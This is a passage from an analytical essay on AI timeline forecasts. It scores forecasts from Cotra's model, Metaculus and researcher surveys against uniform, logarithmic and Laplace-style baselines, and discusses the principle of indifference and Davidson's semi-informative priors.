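| By 2030 | 8% | 10% | −0.3 |
| 2031–2050 | 39% | 20% | +1.0 |
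| 2051–2100 | 31% | 50% | −0.7 |
| After 2100 | 22% | 20% | +0.1 |

If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the median of Cotra's model will have been 17 years too late, but the model will have scored one bit better than the uniform prior. If it arrives in 2029, the uniform prior will have scored better, because the model assumed slow algorithmic progress and so put too little probability on the 2020s. Assuming that it arrives by 2050, the model has the better expected score unless the chance of arrival by 2030 is above about 75%.

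All of this is conditional, because neither AGI nor transformative AI has arrived. Alexander could check Cotra's forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms against measurements, so their successes and failures are real. He could check the forecast date of AGI only against newer forecasts, which might also be wrong.

Karnofsky's 2021 *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method while agreeing with most of the criticisms of it. Epoch AI's summary explains that the date when training one enormous model becomes affordable could serve as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI arrives, because such training is a brute-force route and someone may find a cheaper one first. On that reading, a date that turns out too late doesn't count much against the method. But Cotra also offered 2050 as a median, which should be too late only half the time.

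Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk and the best-known critic of Cotra's model, was closer on the date. He rejected biological comparisons altogether and expected AI sooner. According to Alexander's earlier post, *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky gave few numbers apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030. Without a full distribution, nobody can work out how much better his forecast would score than Cotra's model or a uniform prior.

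### Epoch AI's weights

Another commenter on Leong's post defended Metaculus by citing the weight Epoch AI gave it in *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla 2023). Eight staff members judged how likely each of five sources was to be well calibrated on AI timelines, and Epoch AI averaged their answers. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, got a weight of 0.40, Metaculus 0.23, Cotra's personal forecast 0.17, Karnofsky's 0.12, and AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers 0.08. The weighted combination gave a 25% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030 and 57% by 2050.

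Weighting forecasters by their likely calibration assumes that some have more skill than others. If all five were guessing, there would be no reason to trust Samotsvety five times as much as the survey. But the weights had to add up to one and a uniform prior wasn't an option, so even a staff member who thought all five sources were poor would have had to divide the full weight among them. Metaculus's weight of 0.23 is a share of relative trust, not a 23% chance that Metaculus is right. Epoch AI itself said it was unclear how accurate Metaculus users' long-term AI forecasts are. The weights show that informed people believed in forecasting skill, but measured scores are needed to tell whether they were right.

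### The unknown threshold

Sceptics can accept every trend in this argument and reply that trends in compute show when each amount becomes affordable, but not how much is enough for AGI. Cotra's anchors run from $10^{28}$ to $10^{41}$ FLOP, a range that takes about 33 years to cross at the growth rate Cotra assumed. Sarma and colleagues add that such models assume, without demonstrating, that brain-like amounts of compute would produce AGI. It may be that no amount of compute would be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. If he is right, more compute alone wouldn't help.

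Faster growth weakens the first part of this reply. If growth were 10.7-fold a year, developers would cross the whole range in under 13 years, so the exact threshold would matter much less. But they probably couldn't sustain that rate for 13 years, because spending can't outgrow the economy for long.

LeCun's objection is more serious, but it only justifies giving compute models less weight. Someone who thinks these models have only an even chance of being relevant, and would otherwise use a uniform prior, should average their forecasts with that prior. With Cotra's model, the average puts about a 30% probability on the years from 2031 to 2050, still well above the uniform prior's 20%.

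So it would be surprising if a uniform prior were the best available forecast. The published forecasts could still be worse, though, because they may overestimate the chance of AGI in the coming decades. In October 2022, Metaculus gave a 63% chance of AGI by 2050, while a uniform prior over the following century gives 28%. The Metaculus forecast has the better expected log score only if the true chance is above about 45%.

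## The case for watching how forecasts move

Mukobi's other claim, that changes in the forecasts show how informed opinion has changed, requires much less of the forecasters. It can be true even if people were wrong to change their minds, and researchers can check it before AGI arrives. A pollster can measure how voters' views of a tax have changed without knowing whether the tax would work. Similarly, a researcher can measure how AI scientists' expectations have changed by asking enough of them the same question twice.

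A shift to earlier forecasts only shows that AGI is nearer than people used to think if something about AI changed their minds and they drew roughly the right conclusion from it. A published date can also move because enthusiasts joined a forecasting website or because somebody reworded the question.

### How fast a date approaches

Suppose a forecaster always says that AGI is twenty years away. The predicted date is 2036 in 2016 and 2046 in 2026, so it has moved ten years later while the wait has stayed the same. If the forecaster sticks to 2036 instead, the wait falls from twenty years to ten because ten years have passed. The predicted date moves earlier only if the wait falls by more than those ten years, as it does when the forecaster says 2036 in 2016 and 2031 in 2026, which cuts the wait from twenty years to five.

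A uniform prior falls between the first two cases. Over the hundred years from 2021 to 2120, its median is the end of 2070. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, six of those years drop out, and the median of the remaining 94 is the end of 2073. So someone who holds this prior and learns only that AGI hasn't arrived yet will move their median six months later every year.

### Metaculus since 2020

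Metaculus opened its question about the first general AI system in August 2020. To count, a single system must show expertise in many fields, do robotic assembly from instructions, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it. Sarma and colleagues put the median forecast in 2020 at about 2070, which is also the median of the uniform prior.

For later readings, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about conscious AI, gives the median for January 2022 and June 2025. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives it for 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Longterm Wiki saved copies of the page in February and March 2026. The rest are from Metaculus's own pages.

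| When | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 |
| January 2022 | 2055 | 33 |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | October 2031 | 8 |
| Late 2024 | January 2032 | 7 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
| June 2025 | 2033 | 8 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 4 |

Someone who held the uniform prior in 2020 and learned nothing afterwards would now have a median of 2073. The Metaculus median is more than forty years earlier, so its users were responding to something.

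Nearly all of the movement happened by 2023, though. The median forecast date became about 38 years earlier between 2020 and The Decoder's article, but only eleven months earlier in the roughly three years after it. The forecast wait has halved since 2023, from about eight years to about four, mostly because about three years have passed.

The median also moved later for a while, from April 2030 in early 2025 to April 2033 in February 2026. It moved back about three years for each year that passed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median and the date by which forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI both moved two years later over roughly the same period.

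Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI has had a similar history. Its median forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and had moved to January 2026 by the time of The Decoder's article. In mid-2026 the question was still open, with a median of September 2027.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Grace's team has asked about HLMI four times. The table gives the year by which the pooled answers reach a 50% chance of HLMI, with the number of years away in brackets. The 2022 sample size comes from Grace and colleagues. The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about a survey that the team ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

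| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 (45) | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) |

From 2016 to 2022, the forecast HLMI date moved one year earlier, so the wait shrank by about one year per year. The date then moved 13 years earlier in one year, and another five by the end of 2024. Extrapolating this trend would be a mistake, because if the wait had kept falling as fast as it did from 2022 to 2023, it would have reached zero in 2025.

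The two columns of dates are more than half a century apart, but they moved together. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for the automation of all occupations fell by 35%. By the end of 2024, they had fallen by a further 25% and 20%. This is good evidence for Mukobi's view. The wording of a question can affect the level of the answer enormously while having much less effect on how the answer changes over time.

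Researchers changed their minds less about particular tasks. On the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. If a task was ten years away in 2022, moving its date one year earlier made it eight years away in 2023, because a year had also passed between the surveys. So the large revision to HLMI wasn't simply the sum of the revisions to the listed tasks.

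Between 2016 and 2019, researchers' forecasts for some tasks moved much earlier, while their forecast for human-level machine intelligence barely changed. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 researchers, most of them in late 2019. These researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas those surveyed in 2016 had said 2059. Yet they gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey when its responses are pooled the same way.

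Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the pooled date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. That is a large shift in just over three years, but with so few people it could be chance. They also reviewed 19 surveys since 1972. Most pooled dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. A reader following the surveys in 2020 would have concluded that AGI was getting further away.

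### Checking the RAND summary

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, where many people will see these numbers, copies the 2022 and 2023 dates correctly but misdescribes some of the questions behind them. According to the review, "full automation of labor" requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions were "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents overlooked this instruction, which might explain part of the gap between the two dates.

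The review's methods chapter also defines HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is the definition in Müller and Bostrom's older survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Grace's respondents were forecasting something much harder. The wrong definition makes it seem that the 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation separates an easy target from a hard one, when the two targets are nearly the same.

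According to the review, framing the same definition differently changes forecasts by ten to fifteen years. In the 2023 survey, forecasts under the two framings of the HLMI question differed by 17 years, more than the well-known 13-year shift between surveys. The framing difference did not cause that shift, because the survey used both framings in both years and gave them equal weight.

*Futures with Digital Minds* gives the 2022 forecast as 2050 but describes the move to 2047 as a 13-year shift, which would be correct only if the 2022 forecast were 2060.

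### The LEAP panel

LEAP's conditional median for the arrival of AGI is 2050 for experts, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates come from a single round of questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, so they can't yet show how the forecasts move.

The panel did answer one older question again. In the summer of 2025 and nine months later, panelists forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

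The same informed people answered twice, so newcomers can't have caused the slight overall rise. But individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

### What spoils a comparison

Two forecast dates are comparable only if similar people answered the same question and their answers were pooled in the same way. On Metaculus, the forecasters have changed a great deal. The weak-AGI question had about 20 forecasters at first, 747 in 2023 by The Decoder's count, and about 1,800 in mid-2026.

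New arrivals can move a median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five of twenty forecasters say 2035 and fifteen say 2070, so the median is 2070. If thirty more join and all say 2035, the median becomes 2035. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. Some of the fall in the Metaculus median from 2070 may therefore be due to who joined, although the public medians don't show how much.

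Grace's surveys have this problem too. The 2022 survey went to people who had published at two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Grace and colleagues looked for an effect of this change on opinion and found no notable one. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team samples. If people at those companies expect AGI sooner, as their leaders do, the survey's date is later than it would be if they were fully represented.

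Surveying the same people again avoids most of this, but some of them won't reply. Among the 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again, 14% of those who replied had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, so the 49 who replied may have leaned towards later dates from the start.

Changing the definition between surveys can hide a shift in opinion as well as create the appearance of one. Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. That is an easier target than HLMI, so the forecast date should have been earlier. It was slightly later, 2060 instead of 2058, so expected timelines may have lengthened by more than two years.

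Even the method of pooling respondents' answers changes the forecast. Averaging the 2016 respondents' probabilities for each year gives 2061, while the method that Zhang and colleagues prefer gives 2058. That three-year difference is larger than the whole change that Grace's team found between 2016 and 2022.

The most extreme effect of wording comes from a question about human extinction by 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked in 2023. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, reports that the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds of one in some number, and saw examples of other unlikely events for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. If the institute had asked the question one way one year and the other way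 the next, people's fear of extinction would have seemed to collapse.

Readers can also mistake a forecast of panelists' opinions for a forecast of AI progress. One LEAP question asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. After critics objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario by 2030, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. LEAP's AGI question is also partly a forecast of opinion, because the panel itself decides when AGI has arrived. The 2050 date could therefore move because panelists expect their colleagues to apply a stricter standard for AGI.

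### From opinion to AGI

People might reasonably trust changes in a forecast more than the date it gives. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still correctly shows a five-degree rise. Likewise, if forecasters' dates are always fifteen years too early, the bias cancels when we subtract one date from another, so the change is as informative as it would be from unbiased forecasters.

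This works only if the bias stayed constant, and it may not have. An impressive new model provides real evidence about AI, but the excitement that follows can also draw enthusiasts to a forecasting site and make existing forecasters less cautious. The forecast date then moves because of both the evidence and the excitement, and subtracting the earlier date from the later one can't separate their effects.

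Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models all show it independently. But the big moves came at nearly the same time. Metaculus's median for general AI moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in the year before The Decoder's article, and the researchers' HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between their 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both groups were probably reacting to the same few products, so their agreement confirms that informed opinion changed but is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems. The change was at least partly a response to real advances, but it is harder to judge whether people reacted by the right amount.

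Forecasters sometimes publish their reasons, so readers can see what led to a revision. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI for programming. Part of the revision came from measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Newer models had continued a fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length that an Automated Coder would need to manage from three years to one, having been impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's later results can confirm or refute the doubling time, but the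 required task length is a judgement, and a more sceptical person could have seen the same model and left it at three years.

In August the same forecasters changed how they modelled progress, adding estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates hardly moved. They say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they feel somewhat more confident as a result, a change that the dates alone would not show.

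Forecasts moved again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Eli Lifland's median forecast for when an AI could take over AI research went from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that forecasts moved in the right direction, but that many people were only catching up with things they should have noticed months before. If so, opinion changed in November in response to evidence that had been building up for some time. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened and also thinks that forecasters have mostly been too slow.

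Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasters have moved too far. Naam argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam also argues that, according to data from inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks AI can handle grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts predict. Naam and Mowshowitz would both accept that informed opinion moved sharply that autumn, but they disagree about whether AGI had come any closer, which the forecasts can't settle.

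## What should count as chance

A uniform prior can't cover an endless series of future years. If every year had a one-in-a-million chance, the first two million years would add up to 200%. If every year had no chance, the total would be zero instead of 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that the standard rules of probability allow no uniform distribution over any endless list of outcomes. Theorists disagree about the rule responsible, which covers adding up infinitely many probabilities, but dropping it doesn't help here. Every year and every century would then have zero probability, so AGI would have no chance of arriving by any given date.

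Anyone who uses a uniform prior therefore has to choose a last year. The only special merit of a hundred-year window is the convenience of giving each year a 1% probability.

### One forecast, three windows

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years, 30% in the twenty years after that and 20% in the following seventy, spread evenly within each period. That works out at 5% a year, then 1.5%, then about 0.29%. Against a uniform prior of 1% a year, the forecast's lead in bits is

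$$\log_2\frac{5}{1} = 2.32 \qquad \log_2\frac{1.5}{1} = 0.58 \qquad \log_2\frac{20/70}{1} = -1.81$$

depending on which period AGI arrives in. If the forecast's probabilities are right, its expected lead is

$$0.5(2.32) + 0.3(0.58) + 0.2(-1.81) = 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

If the uniform prior is right instead, the weights become 10%, 20% and 70%, and the forecast's expected lead is −0.92 bits. The two expected leads are nearly equal and opposite, so if the true probabilities are a blend of the forecast and the prior, the forecast has a positive expected lead once its share of the blend passes about half. At that point, the true chance of AGI in the first ten years is about 29%.

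The next table repeats the comparison with a thirty-year window, in which the uniform prior gives each year a 3.3% chance, and a thousand-year window, in which it gives each year 0.1%.

| AGI arrives in | Forecast, per year | Lead over 30-year prior | Lead over 100-year prior | Lead over 1,000-year prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 5% | +0.58 | +2.32 | +5.64 |
| Years 11–30 | 1.5% | −1.15 | +0.58 | +3.91 |
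| Years 31–100 | 0.29% | unlimited | −1.81 | +1.51 |

If AGI arrives twenty years from now, the forecast beats the hundred-year prior by 0.58 bits and loses to the thirty-year prior by 1.15 bits. It beats the thousand-year prior if AGI arrives at any time in the next hundred years, because that prior puts 90% of its probability on later centuries. Making the prior's window ten times longer adds 3.32 bits to the forecast's lead. With a long enough window, almost any forecast of AGI within a lifetime will beat a uniform prior if AGI does arrive within that lifetime.

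The lead is unlimited because the thirty-year prior gives later years zero probability, and the log score of an event with zero probability is minus infinity. The forecast likewise gives zero probability to years after year 100. A more careful forecaster would reserve 10% for the remaining nine centuries. This would lower every lead over the thousand-year prior by 0.15 bits, but the forecast would trail that prior by only 3.17 bits if AGI arrived that late. We can compare the forecast fairly with the thirty-year prior by considering only cases in which AGI arrives within thirty years. The forecast then gives 62.5% to the first ten years and 37.5% to the next twenty, and its expected lead, if the forecast is right, is only 0.26 bits.

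None of these windows is neutral. Someone with the thirty-year prior is certain that AGI will arrive within thirty years and gives it a one-in-three chance of arriving within ten. Someone with the thousand-year prior gives it a 1% chance of arriving within ten years.

### What a uniform prior implies each year

The choice of window also fixes the hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In a window of $N$ years of which $k$ have passed without AGI, the remaining years share all the probability equally, so the hazard is

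$$h = \frac{1}{N-k}$$

A uniform prior over the next hundred years gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the first year. If AGI still hasn't arrived, its chance of arriving in the following year rises to 2% after fifty years, 10% after ninety and 100% after 99.

Probably no one believes this. After fifty years without AGI, most people would leave their estimate for the following year alone, or lower it because the problem had turned out to be hard. The uniform prior's hazard rises only because the last year is getting closer, so it would rise just as fast if everyone stopped working on AI tomorrow. Someone could defend a rising hazard by pointing out that AI research gets more people and more computing power every year, but the uniform prior doesn't take that growth into account.

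Such a rise makes sense when there is a real deadline. If a country must by law hold an election by a certain date, the chance that it will hold one in the next month rises as the date gets closer. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, says that people should use a uniform distribution only if they have an end-point by which they are confident that AGI will exist. Few people have such a date. If the end-point is arbitrary, so is the probability for each year, which also drops suddenly to zero once the end-point has passed.

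The forecast in the example has a more believable pattern. Its hazard is 5% in the first year, 3% in the eleventh and 1.4% in the thirty-first, so long failure counts as a sign of difficulty. (Within each period the hazard still rises, because the forecast is flat there too.)

### Flat in what?

The usual defence of a uniform prior is that someone with no reason to think one year likelier than another should give each the same probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference in 1921 and warned that it "may lead to paradoxical and even contradictory conclusions". Norton retells Keynes's simplest example in *Problems for Probability*. If we know nothing about a book's colour, we have as much reason to think it is red as not red, so the chance of red is 50%. By the same reasoning, black and blue each have a 50% chance too, so the three chances add up to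 150%, which is impossible.

Guy Raveh's coin flip between two periods has the same defect if anyone uses it more than once. If it is applied separately to whether AGI will arrive in the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s, each decade gets 50%, which adds up to 150%. A coin flip is a usable baseline only for a single question whose two periods are already fixed. Even then, the comparison depends heavily on where the periods are divided. The example forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, the same as a coin flip. It gives an 80% chance of arrival within thirty years, which scores 0.68 bits better than the coin if AGI arrives by then and 1.32 bits worse if it doesn't.

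Dividing the future into equal years avoids this contradiction, but there is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we are indifferent about the length of the side, the chance that the next cube has a side of less than half a foot is 1/2. But a cube that small has faces of less than a quarter of a square foot and a volume of less than an eighth of a cubic foot, so the chance is 1/4 if we are indifferent about area and 1/8 if we are indifferent about volume.

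Something similar happens with the wait for AGI. Suppose we know only that AGI is between ten and a hundred years away, and that progress is steady. Researchers then cover between 1% and 10% of the distance from today to AGI each year. The chance of AGI within twenty years is 11% if we treat every wait in that range as equally likely, but 56% if we treat every speed as equally likely, because any speed above 5% a year is fast enough. Norton gives a similar example from physics, where a uniform distribution over the wavelengths of visible light is not uniform over its frequencies.

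We could also be indifferent about the logarithm of the wait. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) asks why someone with only vague knowledge of a quantity should choose a distribution that is flat in the quantity itself, when their knowledge of its logarithm is just as vague. With a prior that is flat in the logarithm, every doubling of the wait is equally likely, so AGI is as likely to take between one and two years as between fifty and a hundred. For waits between one year and a hundred, the chance that AGI arrives within $t$ years is

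$$P(\text{wait} \le t) = \frac{\log t}{\log 100}$$

This logarithmic prior gives 50% to waits of up to ten years, 24% to waits of ten to thirty years and 26% to longer ones, almost the same as the example forecast's 50%, 30% and 20%. If the forecast is right, its expected lead across these three periods is 0.97 bits over the hundred-year uniform prior but only 0.02 bits over the logarithmic one. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have produced nearly the same forecast by treating each doubling of the wait, rather than each year, as equally likely. Beating a uniform prior is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about AI.

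The logarithmic prior also needs arbitrary limits, one at each end. Changing the shortest possible wait from a year to a month raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 50% to 68%.

### The philosophers' dispute

Philosophers call problems of this kind Bertrand's paradoxes, after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The best-known one asks for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how we apply indifference. Bertrand concluded that the question is badly posed.

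Recent work has made that verdict more exact. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference about a random chord requires only that turning the circle make no difference, and every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with that. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) argues that indifference can never produce a "notion of size" by itself. Indifference gives a unique answer once somebody has supplied one, but it provides no basis for choosing between notions of size. For AGI, somebody has to decide whether to assign equal probabilities to equal numbers of years, equal doublings of the wait or equal multiples of computing power.

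The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring equivalent ways of stating a problem to give the same probabilities, which sometimes leaves only one possible answer. For waiting times, a natural version of this requirement is that the prior should stay the same if we stretch every wait by the same factor. Only the logarithmic prior meets it, and only if we set no limits on the wait, in which case the probabilities no longer add up to 100%. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* argues that Jaynes's solution fails and that the paradox still refutes the general principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a milder view. It accepts using indifference to find the chance of picking the right door out of three, and cautions only against using it too widely.

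Physics suggests that the right choice is a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways of counting the equally likely arrangements of a group of particles. Photons follow one, electrons follow another, and no known particles follow the third. Nobody could have worked this out from the principle of indifference alone. Likewise, how AI progress works determines whether years or multiples of computing power are the better unit for AGI, so anyone who picks a unit is making a claim about AI.

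Norton objects to using probabilities here at all. The first part of Keynes's principle, that we shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason, is harmless. Norton thinks the mistake is the second part, that we should express this with equal probabilities. Someone who is completely ignorant has no more reason to expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s than in the 2030s alone. But the probabilities of the two decades add up, so the longer period must get a higher probability unless the 2040s get zero.

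Norton's view partly supports Raveh, who said that no default distribution came to mind, because it implies that there may not be one. But without a default distribution, nobody can score a forecast against chance, so the claim that forecasts do no better than chance has no definite meaning.

### Laplace's rule

A baseline can do without a last year if it learns from failure. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised his rule of succession for someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ failures, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+2)$. The chance that the next $m$ years all fail is

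$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\cdots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance that AGI arrives within $m$ years is therefore

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Davidson counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%. At the end of 2026, 70 years have passed without it, and the chance by the same date is 10/81, or about 12%. As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains, something that hasn't happened in $N$ years has an even chance of taking at least another $N+1$, so the median wait is now 71 years.

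Laplace's rule and a uniform prior over the next hundred years give similar chances of AGI arriving within ten years, 12% and 10%. But after another fifty years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the following year would have fallen from 1.4% to 0.8% under Laplace's rule and risen from 1% to 2% under the uniform prior.

The rule still requires a judgement about when to start counting. Davidson also considers starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. This raises the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 12% to 27%.

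A bigger problem is that the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. In 1956, it would have given a 99% chance of AGI by now. These figures also depend on the length of a trial. Davidson calculates that switching from one-year to two-year trials lowers the chance for the first ten years to 83%, while one-month trials raise it to 99%. The length makes little difference now, since monthly trials give 12.5% for the next ten years and yearly ones 12.3%, but only because so many trials have already failed.

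### Reference classes

Davidson keeps the idea of learning from failure but replaces the 50% chance of success in the first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the result as a generalisation of Laplace's rule. If the chance of success in the first year was $1/N$, then in the version Davidson mostly uses, the chance of AGI within $m$ years after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+N-1}$$

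Laplace's rule is the case where $N$ is 2. Davidson prefers 300, which gave a chance of 16/379, or about 4%, of AGI by 2036 as of the end of 2020. Choosing 300 amounts to thinking in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

The value of $N$ comes from reference classes, which are groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some way. For each class, Davidson estimates how often such projects succeed over a long period and uses that to calculate the chance of success in the first year. For example, a 25% chance of success within a hundred years implies a first-year chance of 1 in 300.

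| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technology that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
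| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class, Davidson lists eleven scientific and technological successes that took a median of 75 years, then adjusts for having picked only successes. The second class gives an upper limit, because AGI can't be more likely than transformative technology in general. The third is a check on the method, which would be suspect if applying it to every ambitious project predicted implausibly many breakthroughs. The fourth class, conjectures, has the best data but resembles AGI the least. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gave a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

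Counting years ignores how much work goes into each one, so Davidson also counts a trial for every 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or in the computing power of the largest training run. Both have been growing fast, so more trials fit into each year, and the central estimates rise to 8% and 15%. Davidson then averages the three methods, giving some weight to AGI being impossible and less weight to any method that gave AGI a high chance of arriving before 2020. The final estimate is about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate falls to 4.6%.

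Davidson describes these as reasonable beliefs for someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI had arrived. That is a good definition of chance for this subject, because such a person knows how long the field has existed and how fast it has grown, but nothing about what AI systems can do. If published forecasts are no better than that person's, then watching AI develop hasn't improved them.

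The same formula shows how low the first-year chance must be to produce a sceptical forecast. Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05%. To get 0.05% after seventy years of failure, the first-year chance would have to be about 1 in 20,000, and Davidson thinks anything below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify. The long record of failure isn't enough to justify Bouchard's forecast, though the weaknesses of current AI systems, which the formula leaves out, may be good reasons for it.

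### Metaculus's definition

Forecasting sites have to define chance in order to calculate scores. The Baseline score on Metaculus uses a coin flip for yes-or-no questions and, for date questions, a distribution that is flat over the question's range. If the event happens after the range ends, Metaculus scores the forecast as though the question had been whether it would happen that late. It also mixes a small flat component into every distribution, so no forecast can score minus infinity. This prevents the unlimited leads that appeared with the thirty-year window.

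However, the range is a judgement by the question's writer, who sometimes puts it on a logarithmic scale. A flat distribution on that scale gives each early year more probability than each later one. Metaculus's range for the first general AI system ends in 2199. On an ordinary scale starting in 2020, a flat distribution over that range would give about 6% to the first ten years, whereas one over thirty years would give 33%. A writer who knows the subject will probably choose a sensible range, which makes the baseline harder to beat. Any result against a flat baseline, including the CRPS result for Metaculus's AI questions, therefore partly reflects the writer's choices.

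The 50% baseline has a different weakness, which is that beating it may show only that a forecaster knows how often things happen. If only a fifth of a site's yes-or-no questions turn out yes, someone who answers 20% every time, without reading the questions, will beat that baseline by 0.28 bits on average. The average Baseline score on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions up to November 2023 was less than half of that, at 13 points, or 0.13 bits, though the scores would be higher if they didn't count as zero for the time before a person's first forecast.

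Metaculus also has a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It needs no definition of chance, but the Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so they can be used to compare forecasters but not to tell whether any of them forecast well.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

The choice of baseline greatly affects how we judge current forecasts. In mid-2026, Metaculus users gave a 75% chance that the first general AI system would arrive by October 2036, about ten years away. The table treats arrival by that date as a yes-or-no question. Its last column shows the true chance above which the Metaculus forecast has a better expected log score than the baseline.

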